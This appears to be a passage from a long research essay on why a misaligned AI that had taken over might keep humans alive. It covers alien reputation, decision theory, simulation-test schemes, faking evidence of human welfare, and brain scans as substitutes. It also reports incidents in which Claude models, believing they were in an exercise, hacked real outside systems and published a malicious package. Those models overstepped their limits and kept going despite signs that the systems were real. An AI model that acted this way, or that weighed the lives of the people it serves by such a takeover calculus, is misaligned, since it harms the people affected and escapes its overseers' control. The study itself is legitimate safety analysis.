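Hanson and colleagues estimate three numbers from evidence. They use the history of life on Earth to estimate how many very unlikely steps lead to an advanced civilisation, which determines how steeply the chance of one rises with time. They use the date when humanity appeared to estimate how often grabby civilisations appear, assuming that our date is typical of theirs. Finally, they conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see no large altered regions in the sky. If these civilisations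 spread slowly, we would expect to see such regions, since their light would reach us long before the civilisations did.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If one came from Earth, it could meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The paper gives figures for two scenarios:

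| Scenario | 1% chance of a meeting within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light; chance of a civilisation rises with the 6th power of time | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light; 12th power of time | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

Neighbours would also make delay worse for the AI. If two civilisations expand at the same speed and one starts a month late, their border shifts towards the late one by half the distance it would have covered in that month. If the AI meets neighbours on all sides after a billion years, it loses about one part in 8 billion of its territory by starting a month late, ignoring the expansion of the universe. That is seven or eight times the one part in 60 billion it would lose without neighbours, though still very small.

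One forum commenter thought a young AI should expect around a 10% chance of meeting aliens and, if it did, a 10% chance that having preserved humans would make a difference. Together these make *q* 1%. At that value, trust worth one part in 80 million of the AI's future would make up for a month's delay, even at the higher figure.

Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after civilisations meet, such as whether they fight or keep peaceful borders. An AI that accepted the model would therefore know roughly when to expect to meet another civilisation, but not whether its own reputation would matter by then.

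The main criticism of the model concerns the very unlikely steps, which biologists call hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that the evolution of humans, or of something like them, was more predictable than the hard-steps model implies. Critics object that the hard-steps model assumes life evolves independently of changes in the Sun and neglects environmental conditions that could have held back complex life until recently. If they are right, the chance of advanced life doesn't rise so steeply with time, and humanity may not be surprisingly early. That would remove much of the puzzle that Hanson and colleagues' model explains.

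Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a model without hard steps, in which galaxies produce self-spreading machines at a constant rate. If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would fill half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced any. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

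Expansionist neighbours are therefore possible without hard steps, but Kipping's model doesn't predict when an AI would meet them. Humanity's existence is consistent with a nearly empty universe, or with a nearly full one in which we happen to live in a gap. One rule for reasoning from one's own existence gives more weight to universes with more observers, which makes the most likely universe about 63% full. Other rules give different answers, and Kipping notes that nobody has a definitive theory. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that a nearly full universe with a gap around us is in tension with cosmologists' usual assumption that no large region is special.

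*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions a different assumption, that expanding civilisations are easy to see. Hanson and colleagues concede that their estimate of expansion speed no longer holds if these civilisations change their surroundings only subtly. Aliens that spread quietly could be much closer than the table suggests, and might be watching the Earth now. The 2023 letter to future AIs raises this possibility and suggests that aliens who have left life on Earth alone might act against an AI that destroyed it. This is the most favourable case for people, because the aliens would be watching the AI from the start.

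### How the AI makes decisions

The progenitors essay compares what an AI would do under three theories of rational choice.

An AI that follows causal decision theory chooses the action it expects to cause the best results. It would spare people if it expected something in return, such as peaceful relations with aliens or safety from retaliation, but it would have no reason to keep sparing them once it no longer expected such a benefit.

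An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It might spare people if it believes that AIs that spare their makers tend to survive contact with other civilisations and AIs. But it might equally decide that ruthless AIs tend to survive, in which case killing people would be the better news.

An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. Such an AI might spare people so that similar AIs elsewhere would also show restraint. According to the essay, this motive is strongest for such an AI, provided that it would rather coexist with those agents than fight them, and weakest for an AI that considers only what its own choices cause.

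This ranking understates the causal case. Reputation works by ordinary cause and effect, since aliens find out what the AI did and treat it better as a result. An AI that follows causal decision theory can therefore have this motive in full. Functional decision theory adds to it only if the AI benefits from what similar agents do, and an AI that wants paperclips gains nothing when a distant AI spares its own makers.

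A takeover AI would gain if the reasoning that led it to spare humans also led stronger AIs to spare weaker ones, because it might be the weaker one when they meet. Hanson and colleagues treat Earth as equally likely to be early or late in the order of grabby civilisations, so an AI from Earth would have roughly even odds of being the younger party. But its restraint towards people would count only if the stronger AI saw sparing one's makers and sparing a rival as the same decision. The two are quite different, since a rival AI is far more dangerous than a defeated species.

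### Norms among advanced civilisations

Observers might also share norms. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whichever agents' preferences dominate at the largest scale, which could include alien civilisations, superintelligent AIs, simulators or gods. He suggests that they may have norms, as countries have the Geneva Convention. These could develop through contact between members, or advanced societies could arrive at similar values independently. Members might also predict each other's choices and adjust their own to match.

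Bostrom mainly discusses what sort of AI humans should build, but a takeover AI would have the same self-interested reason to comply with the host's norms, since the host could make the AI's future better or worse. He adds that the norms might cover the path a civilisation takes as well as where it ends up. If so, the host might care what happened to people during and after the takeover.

He thinks the host would probably care more about whether a new AI cooperates than about its particular goals, and cooperation depends partly on how easily the AI is satisfied. Humans are fairly easy to satisfy, since most would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. An AI that left its makers some matter and time would give the host a little evidence that it didn't need to take everything.

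The host might also consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. Bostrom considers the possibility that alignment failures usually produce AIs with the same goal. In that case, the host's members might prefer a misaligned newcomer, even a greedy one, because it would share their goal. They would have little reason to hold a takeover against the AI, and perhaps little reason to care whether it had spared anyone.

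*What can we say about the cosmic host* examines how norms could form across interstellar distances. It uses "norm" to mean a rule that several parties follow because they expect each other to follow it. If one party is strong enough to impose a rule while losing almost nothing itself, the paper calls that domination. Messages between stars would take so long that many dealings would be a single exchange, with no chance to build trust gradually. Civilisations might also meet only at the edges of their territories, and would find it hard to check what happened deep inside each other's.

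Earth would be deep inside the AI's territory. An AI that had expanded at half the speed of light for a billion years would have a frontier about 500 million light years from the people it had spared. That distance would make a norm against killing one's makers among the hardest to enforce. The AI could help by moving some people to the frontier, where aliens who met them would at least know that humans still existed. The 2023 letter suggests that humans could serve as ambassadors to alien races.

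### Buyers, guardians and successors

Some observers might want people alive for reasons unrelated to trust. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, lists compensation from aliens as a possible reason for an AI to keep humans alive. These aliens might care about humans or want to study another evolved species. They would need to check only that the people are real, not that the AI is honest in general, which removes most of the signalling problem. The difficulty is finding aliens who want humans in particular and wouldn't settle for stored brain scans.

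A takeover AI might also meet an alien AI that still serves the species that built it. That species would be horrified if the takeover AI had killed humanity, so the alien AI might refuse to deal with the takeover AI or punish it. The progenitors essay treats this as a reason to keep humans alive as a hedge, since a takeover AI can't know in advance which kind of AI it will meet.

If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, there may be few such guardians, but even a few would give the AI a reason to spare humans. Suppose one in 1,000 of its neighbours still serves its makers, and that neighbour's goodwill is worth a millionth of the AI's future. The AI then expects to lose a billionth of its future by offending it, which is eight times what it would lose by waiting a month.

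*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans use radio messages to give an AI a reason to treat them well. The message would warn aliens not to run any code that arrives from Earth, and would ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well. Humans would promise to do the same for any AI the aliens built. One commenter objected that the aliens are too far away, in unknown directions, and that the broadcast would need too much energy. Another replied that the main purpose was to influence the AI on Earth. In the same way, someone under attack might shout out of an open window without knowing whether the police are outside, hoping the attacker will worry that they are.

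The comparison works only if the attacker thinks someone might hear. An AI that knew how weak the signal was would hardly change its estimate, and aliens would not have to follow the rule. The proposal's best feature is that it might make the AI wait. If humans aimed the message at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the AI would have to wait about 5 million years to be sure no one there was going to answer.

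The AI might also worry about agents it creates itself. According to the 2023 letter, it could never fully control its distant copies because nothing travels faster than light, and their goals might drift. Sparing its makers would help establish a rule that agents don't kill those who created them. These agents would be much easier to convince than aliens, because they would exist within years and could inherit complete records of what happened.

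However, the AI's example includes the takeover. A successor that followed it exactly would overthrow the AI and then keep it running on a tiny share of its former resources. That is better for the AI than being destroyed, but the AI has more direct ways to protect itself. One critic of the letter suggested sending a ship to every colony each decade or century, with the AI's original instructions and enough force to put down a rebellion. A successor that no longer shared the AI's goals would also have no obvious reason to follow its example, unless other agents would judge the successor too.

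### Inspecting minds

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one AI might be able to examine another's mind and see whether it intended to steal, instead of having to guess. Two AIs could redesign themselves to make such checks easy, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trusted to represent them. If this worked, an AI would have little need for humans to vouch for it.

The progenitors essay replies that an AI would take a serious risk by opening its mind to a stranger. The stranger might learn the AI's capabilities and goals and find weaknesses to exploit, and might also be advanced enough to present a harmless-looking mind while hiding its real aims. The AI can instead point to living people as evidence, without exposing itself.

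This reply is strongest if one side is far more advanced than the other. But after hundreds of millions of years, both may have reached the limits of technology and had plenty of time to work out safe ways of checking each other. The third AI also reduces the danger, since neither side would have to reveal its own design. If the aliens did look inside the AI, they would see that it had spared people only to impress aliens, so sparing them would not be evidence of good character.

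An AI would still have some reason to spare people if aliens could inspect its mind. Aliens who objected to the killing itself would learn about it from the AI's memories, and an AI that hadn't killed people would have less to hide. The better the aliens are at inspecting minds, the more the motive depends on finding aliens who care about what happened to people.

### Faking the evidence

The essay quotes a friend who asked what would happen if people were "just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". If evidence is easy to fake, the AI could kill everyone and fake evidence of happy humans. Aliens who expected this would stop asking for evidence, and the AI would have no reason to produce any, real or fake. The essay gives no strong answer, but notes that an AI that really had spared its makers would want to make this easy to check. It could invite outside observers or leave durable records.

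A better answer, at least about survival, is that an AI would gain very little by killing people and faking the evidence. If it had alien neighbours and sparing people would delay it by a month, the deception would save about one part in 8 billion of its future. If aliens who discovered the deception would withhold cooperation worth a thousandth of that future, the AI would lose on average unless the chance of discovery were below one in 8 million. Few AIs could be that confident of escaping discovery, especially by a civilisation they had never met.

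The AI also couldn't tamper with the evidence in light and radio signals that left the Earth before the takeover, because no ship can overtake them. Aliens with good enough instruments could learn from these signals that people had existed and roughly how they lived. The 2023 letter suggests that aliens might use such signals, or their own observations, to tell survivors from people whom the AI had recreated after killing everyone. But the old signals can't show what happened after the takeover, and the AI would control most of the later ones.

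Aliens would find it much harder to check whether people were living well than whether they were alive. An AI that could alter brains might produce people who sincerely said they were happy, and aliens who had never met an unaltered human would have little to compare them with. Reputation therefore gives the AI a stronger reason to keep people alive than to let them live as they choose.

### Observers who don't care, or who prefer ruthlessness

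The essay also concedes that people may be too unimportant to come up when AIs bargain. Honey bees have been useful to humans for most of history, but no one chooses allies by how they treat bees. Australia objects to Japanese whaling but still deals with Japan on other matters. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists advanced civilisations that might ignore the treatment of humans entirely, including some that hide from everyone and some that shut down for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing takes less energy.

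Observers who don't care how the AI treated people only lower *q*. Even if 99 civilisations out of 100 were indifferent, the AI would still have a reason to please the hundredth. Observers who preferred ruthless AIs would weaken that reason more, because they could cancel out those who preferred merciful ones. The critic of the 2023 letter expected most aliens to be machines, and advised the AI to ally with other machines that had escaped their makers and shared its goals.

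Ruthless AIs might well forgive the killing of humans, but it is less clear why they would reward it. An AI that wanted its rivals to believe it would retaliate fiercely if attacked could spare a harmless species without weakening that threat. If it destroyed everyone it no longer needed, its partners would also have to worry that it would one day do the same to them. Ruthless observers would have a stronger reason to object to sparing humans if humans were likely to side with a rival the AI met. The progenitors essay lists this among the reasons an AI might see humans as dangerous. A small, closely guarded population would be of little use to a rival, but the more closely the AI guarded people, the less generous it would look.

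### Cheaper ways to earn trust

An AI could try to show that it is trustworthy after meeting the aliens. It could keep a series of small agreements, hand over a few galaxies as a deposit that it would forfeit if it broke a larger agreement, or stop expanding a little short of the agreed border. These signals have advantages over preserving people. Aliens could check them at the border, and the AI could make them as large as needed. A gift of galaxies would also benefit the aliens directly, while most of them would gain nothing from the survival of a distant species.

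But the AI would be doing all of these things while a powerful neighbour was watching, so they would show how it treats an equal that could hurt it. An alien civilisation that feared becoming weaker later would still want to know how the AI behaves when no one can stop it. The best evidence of that would be how it treated people when it had no one to impress. The same treatment would be weaker evidence if the AI had always expected to be observed.

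The AI also has to decide whether to keep humans alive long before it can learn what other civilisations and AIs want. Keeping them alive has extra option value because the AI might later need evidence that it spared them. By contrast, it can wait to offer galaxies until it meets another civilisation or AI.

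## The chance that the AI is being tested in a simulation

If the AI's whole world is a computer simulation, someone may be running it to see how the AI treats people once it has power over them, and may reward it or switch it off depending on what it does. An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them in case it is being tested. Simulators, if there are any, could already be watching, whereas aliens who might judge the AI by how it treats people are far away and may not exist.

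### Nelson's proposal

On the blog that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson uses a puzzle to illustrate his 2007 scheme for deterring a hostile AI. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would build a hostile one by mistake. Nobody can tell in advance which of them would succeed, so they flip a coin to decide who builds.

Before the toss, Alice makes a public promise. If she wins, her friendly AI will build the hostile AI that Bob would have built, put it in a simulated world and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won. If the hostile AI seizes power but leaves people reasonably free, the friendly AI will let it keep running, and otherwise will shut it off. The hostile AI therefore exists whoever wins, and it sees the same things either way, so it can't tell whether its world is real.

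Nelson gives the hostile AI a payoff of 0.999 for taking over and sparing people, whether the world is real or a test. Taking over without regard for people gives it 1 if the world is real and 0 if it is a test, because the friendly AI shuts it off. The AI therefore does better by sparing people if it thinks the chance of a test is above 0.001. In Nelson's model, the AI judges explanations by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce what it sees, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. The AI would still spare people if the test explanation were about 10 bits longer than the explanation that the world is real, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

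In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga published a similar argument about a human villain. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't be sure that he isn't the duplicate, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not surrender in that position. Nelson admitted that people would dismiss such an argument as idiotic, and asked only whether an AI might accept it.

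### When the hedge is worth it

The general condition has four parts. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that its world is a test, and *c* its preservation cost if the world is real. In a test, it gets *r* for sparing people and *f* for failing to. All the payoffs are shares of the future it would have after a real takeover in which it spared no one. The AI expects

sparing people: (1 − p)(1 − c) + p × r

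killing people: (1 − p) + p × f

so it spares them if

p × (r − f) > (1 − p) × c

Nelson's hostile AI cares only about its reward signal, which simulators can supply without giving up much. An AI that wants to fill galaxies with paperclips is harder to satisfy, because the simulators have to give it some of their own matter. Suppose they would give it one part in 10 million of a universe like ours for sparing people, and that sparing people delays it by a month, which is one part in 60 billion of its future. If it gets nothing for failing the test, it spares people as long as it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above about one in 6,000. A year's delay would raise that threshold to about one in 500.

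### The 2024 version

David Matolcsi set out a more detailed scheme in a forum post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles much of the universe, he wants it to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations would have to fool an AI that was just clever enough to take over its world but had not yet built anything much cleverer. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the simulators could use physical planets under a fake sky.

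To pass the test, an AI has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. It then has to change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it can work out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it starts trying to find out. As it expands through space, it may become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would bother to build so much of a universe. But by then it would already have changed its code to leave people alone.

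An AI that passes the test gets 10 planets in the real universe. If it cares only about planets, sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it 10 if its world is a test, so it should spare them if the chance of a test is above one in 11. Matolcsi would give the AI fewer planets if it killed people while taking over, and only two if it kept people only as uploads, because he wants them physically alive. Simulators can ask for living people even if they are no more useful to the AI than brain scans.

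A month's delay loses the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, so ten planets would not make up for it. Matolcsi therefore proposes that the simulators find out how much each AI expects to lose and give it considerably more. He thinks a year's delay would lose an AI at most one part in 100 million of its reachable resources, even with expanding aliens nearby. He also thinks enough people would readily give up one part in 10 million of humanity's future resources to compensate the AIs.

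He would demand more from an AI that wanted only to survive. It would be certain to survive the test if it handed power to a new AI that served humans and protected its predecessor. Its chance of surviving would be 50% if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is being tested, and that it would survive whatever it did if the world were real. Its overall chance of survival is then at most 92.5% if it harms people unnecessarily, 95% if it spares them, and 100% if it hands over power.

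### Payment has to come from worlds where people succeeded

Matolcsi was answering a post by Soares, which argued that people can't frighten or trick a superintelligence into sparing them. Some of Soares's arguments don't apply to Matolcsi's scheme. Soares said that an AI would see through any simulation built with today's technology, but Matolcsi's simulators are far more advanced. Soares also said that an AI should ignore threats, since giving in to them invites more. This objection applies to Nelson's scheme, which relies on shutting the AI off, but less to Matolcsi's, in which even an AI that fails the test can usually expect a server to run on.

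Soares's main objection is about who would compensate the AI for keeping humans alive. If a hostile AI has taken over here, the people here have nothing to offer it, so the compensation has to come from somewhere else, such as another branch of reality. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, so people might have built a friendly AI in some branches.

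Running more simulations doesn't help if the AI simply wants as much matter as possible. Suppose people succeed in a share *w* of worlds, where they spend a share *B* of their resources on paying AIs in *N* simulations. Each AI that passes gets *B*/*N*. For every real takeover AI, there are *Nw*/(1 − *w*) in simulations. The AI should spare people if

[N × w/(1 − w)] × (B/N) > c, which simplifies to B × w/(1 − w) > c

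The number of simulations cancels out of the AI's expected reward, because running a million simulations makes it almost certain that the AI is in one but also splits the reward a million ways. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises expected resources, but he would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons less consistently and gives more weight to the chance that it is in one.

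The table shows what share of their resources successful civilisations would have to pay to make up for the AI's delay.

| Worlds where people succeed | To offset a month's delay | To offset a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 6.7 billion | 1 part in 560 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 60 million | 1 part in 5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 part in 60,000 | 1 part in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.7% | 20% |
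| 1 in 1 trillion | more than they have | more than they have |

Soares thinks humanity may succeed in only an extremely small share of worlds. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success is describing their own uncertainty, not the share of branches from today in which people succeed, since existing facts may already have settled the outcome in nearly all of them. He calculates that if success is 75 lucky coin flips away, humans in the branches that survive would struggle to buy a single star for those in the branches that lose, even if they paid everything they had.

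The deal to keep people physically alive fails well before that. With a budget of one part in 10 million, it already can't make up for a month's delay at 13 coin flips. Matolcsi agreed in the discussion that the trade becomes difficult if only one branch in a billion succeeds and sparing people delays the AI by a year.

Matolcsi replied that success can't be as rare as Soares suggested if one researcher's career is worth anything. Which people are born depends on tiny physical accidents, so if a single extra researcher could raise the chance of success by one in 10 billion, a few lucky accidents must be able to raise it by at least that much. Soares answered that his figure applied to people who could already hear the AI's factories coming, and that 75 coin flips could change a great deal if they happened 50 years earlier. Matolcsi also argued that the payers need not share our recent history.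 Civilisations that were broadly similar to ours 200 years ago could pay too, and many of them might have been more careful.

This second reply is the better one, but it relies on rescuers who are less like us. Soares pointed out that distant relatives would have many more doomed populations to rescue, and would struggle to tell those that really existed from those that merely could have. He withdrew the second point after the two discussed a bet in private, since simulators could wait until a real alien species near them was about to launch a hostile AI, and base their test on that case. Soares still thought the scheme amounted to aliens buying people from an AI, which they could do openly without simulating anything. But he conceded that a larger share of aliens than he had implied would do this to honour a bargain rather than on a whim.

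The survivors must also be willing to keep Matolcsi's promise. A commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only one part in 100 million of the fortune. But Soares suggested that people in a successful world might find better uses for even small amounts of resources, and that other agents might outbid them for the Earth's matter. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued instead that people would gladly trade far more than a billionth of a universe for their own survival.

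Some proposed bargains don't involve simulations. In acausal trade, two agents that can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act on that prediction. A friendly AI in one branch might make some paperclips because it predicts that a paperclip maximiser in another branch will spare people in return. Evidential cooperation in large worlds requires less detailed prediction, because an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose. Christiano thought this might be enough to make an AI care very slightly about whatever matters a lot to evolved civilisations, while Soares called it "mumbojumbo". Others proposed an insurance pool in which many evolved species would compensate AIs for sparing the species that lost control. Soares expected high premiums because the members' failures would be correlated. Acausal trade also requires those compensating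 a distant AI to work out what it wants, whereas simulators can inspect the AI they have built.

### Simulators who want something else

An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation still has to guess what the simulators want. Soares saw no particular reason to expect them to reward kindness to humans. They might be studying how takeovers happen, or might prefer the AI that pursues its own goals most effectively. Matolcsi thought the most obvious candidates for simulators were the descendants of a civilisation like ours, and that descendants who still served human values would have at least as much reason to simulate this period as hostile AIs would. He hoped an AI would read his post and take it as evidence that people plan to run such simulations.

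As with alien observers, only simulators who reward killing people would offset the AI's motive to spare them, not those with unrelated interests. Suppose the AI sees a 1% chance of simulators who would give it one part in 10 million of a universe for sparing people, and a 0.9% chance of others who would give it the same for killing them. Its expected gain from sparing people is then one part in 10 billion of a universe, about six times what it would lose from a month's delay. If the two chances were equal, the expected gain would be zero.

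One participant suggested that after taking over, the AI could also run simulations of its younger self, so many that young AIs would expect to be in its simulations rather than humanity's. Nelson had listed something similar among the ways his scheme could fail. But an AI that wants as much matter as possible cares about the size of the reward, so its later self would have to offer a larger one than humanity, and Matolcsi doubts that it would want to give up the resources.

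Turchin adds that simulations may be nested, with an unknown number of levels. An AI that escaped from one might only have reached another, so it could not safely assume that the tests were over. The AI would remain uncertain for longer, but it would also have to guess about more simulators.

### Whether harm counts in a simulation

An AI might instead wrongly conclude that it can do as it likes because nothing in a simulation matters. When comparing its options, it should leave out any simulated worlds where its choices make no difference. Even if it were 99% sure that it was in such a world, it would still have to weigh the chance of a test against the chance of reality within the other 1%.

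Some recent AI models have reasoned much less carefully. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents involving its Claude models. Each took place during a security exercise in which Claude had to break into a machine and find hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet, where they broke into outside systems. Anthropic first said, in July, that the models had simply mistaken those systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

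The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. It kept describing the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

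Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the world was real. At one point, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took actions outside the exercise about as often as before. When Anthropic asked it for the chance that a target was real, it said 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Only telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

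Belief in a simulation doesn't explain all of this behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time.

These models were following instructions to hack, not seizing power for themselves, and nobody had suggested that a simulator might be judging how they treated people. They are therefore weak evidence about a far more capable AI, which might read the signs correctly and take a 5% chance of being in a simulation seriously. But they show that doubting whether the world is real doesn't necessarily make an AI cautious. Their task was to find the hidden information, so believing they were in an exercise gave them a reason to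 continue. A takeover AI with the same bias might believe in simulators when that excused what it already wanted to do, but dismiss the possibility that they wanted people spared.

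## Whether records, brain scans or simulations could replace living people

Most of the ways people could be useful to a takeover AI depend on what they know, how they think or how they behave. If the AI could store that information, it might get nearly all of the benefit and let the people die.

### What each substitute keeps

Books, letters and recordings hold only what people put into them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

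A genome would let the AI grow someone with the same genes, but without the original person's memories, language or skills. A brain scan might preserve those too, but it does nothing until the AI runs it as an upload, which requires a working model of how neurons behave and some replacement for the body and its surroundings. The AI could also recreate living people later, but the recreations would only be as accurate as the records it used.

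| Substitute | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written records and recordings | What people wrote, said and did in front of others | Private memories, and responses to anything new |
| Genomes | Inherited biology | Everything people learned |
| Preserved brains | The brain's structure and many of its molecules | Its activity; the AI must still scan it |
| Stored brain scans | Structure at one moment, perhaps including memories | Chemistry the scanner missed, and everything that would have happened next |
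| Running uploads | Memories and responses to new situations, if the scan is good enough | A real body and surroundings |
| People recreated later | Living bodies, and memories if a good scan exists | An unbroken history |

### How much data everyone would take up

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a whole human brain would take up 128 to 180 exabytes at a resolution of 25 nanometres, and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes at 10 nanometres. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

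A list of the brain's connections would be much shorter. A brain has 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between them. Identifying one neuron takes 37 bits, so identifying the two that a synapse connects takes 74. Adding Schmidhuber's 6 bits for the strength of the connection brings the total to 80 bits, or 10 bytes, per synapse. The whole list would take up 1 to 10 petabytes, or 0.001 to 0.01 exabytes.

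Turchin thought that several milligrams of advanced computing material could store exabytes. The last column of the table assumes one exabyte per milligram.

| What the AI stores | One person | 8 billion people | Weight of storage for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 0.75 gigabytes | 6 exabytes | 6 milligrams |
| List of connections | 1 to 10 petabytes | 8 to 80 million exabytes | 8 to 80 kilograms |
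| Raw images at 25 nanometres | 128 to 180 exabytes | 1.0 to 1.4 trillion exabytes | 1,000 to 1,400 tonnes |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes | 16 to 22 trillion exabytes | 16,000 to 22,000 tonnes |

Turchin expected several milligrams to be enough to store the information about humans. That would hold everyone's genome, but the neural connections of only a few hundred to a few thousand people. The error hardly matters to his argument, since even the heaviest option weighs less than a millionth of the 100 billion tonnes he allowed for housing everyone. Compression would reduce the weight further. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method that compresses raw brain images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace.

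### Why a takeover might come before the scanners

Making the scans is much harder than storing them. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers have reconstructed the brain of an adult fruit fly and part of a mouse's visual cortex. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail for such a reconstruction was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Surgeons had removed it while treating epilepsy, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

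Much of the work after imaging is correcting errors in how software traces the neurons. For the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 150 million working years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would require $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. A capable AI could do the proofreading itself, so the largest expense might disappear soon after AIs became good at it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $86 billion.

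Scanning brains also requires microscopes, which an AI can't replace by thinking harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, at present speeds, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Imaging 8 billion brains in the same time would take 240 trillion. A superintelligence could presumably invent much faster scanners and build factories to make them. But an AI could seize power without that ability, especially if people already let it run their armies and infrastructure.

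The AI would also have to turn the scans into working minds. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats this as largely separate from scanning. Computing power may be the easier part. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation with 86 billion neurons that ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. Its wiring was based on coarse brain images and statistics, so it was not a copy of anyone. Nobody yet knows how to work out reliably what a neural circuit does from its structure alone.

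A weak AI that had already won might therefore keep people alive until its scanners were ready, but one that was still fighting might not be able to wait. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. If so, the AIs least able to replace people are also the most likely to kill them before recording them.

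Freezing or chemically fixing brains could help a takeover AI, since it could invent a way to scan them later. Eight billion brains weigh about 11 million tonnes, which an industrial economy could easily handle. The hard part would be reaching people in time, because brain tissue starts to decay soon after death.

### When a scan is good enough

In the option-value example, keeping people alive and deciding later left the AI 6.8 units better off than killing them at once. The example assumed a 1% chance that the AI would find a use for which living people were worth 1,000 units more than any substitute.

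Suppose the AI now has brain scans that recover a fraction *q* of those 1,000 units (*q* had a different meaning in the discussion of reputation). It gets that part whether or not anyone is alive, so living people add only the remaining 1 − *q*. As long as it would still keep them if it found the use, the gain from keeping them alive for now is

0.01 × [1,000 × (1 − q) − 20] − 3

The 20 is what it takes to keep people in the second period, and the 3 is what it takes in the first.

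| Share of the benefit that scans recover | What living people add if the AI finds a use | Gain from keeping people alive for now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 6.8 | Keep them |
| 50% | 500 | 1.8 | Keep them |
| 68% | 320 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 100 | −2.2 | Scan and kill them |

If a scan missed almost a third of what the AI might want, that would be enough to make keeping people alive worthwhile. If the scan captured 98%, living people would add only 20 units, so keeping them alive would not benefit the AI even if it found a use for them.

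A patient AI with a universe to settle might need scans to recover much more of the benefit of keeping people alive before it would accept them as a replacement. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that people will have a use worth a millionth of its future, and keeping them alive would delay it by only a month. It would then keep them alive unless scans recovered more than 99.8% of that benefit. If living people also had a one in a billion chance of destroying its future, the threshold would fall to about 90%. These thresholds leave out the resources needed for the scans. Greenblatt thinks keeping people only as uploads might take far fewer resources than keeping them alive, in which case counting the scans would raise the thresholds only slightly.

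### Killing people reversibly

Turchin asks that if an AI must kill people, it do so reversibly, wait as long as possible first, and keep any brain scans almost forever. He reasons that the AI may find new uses for people, and that it will probably be able to spare the matter and computing power more easily later.

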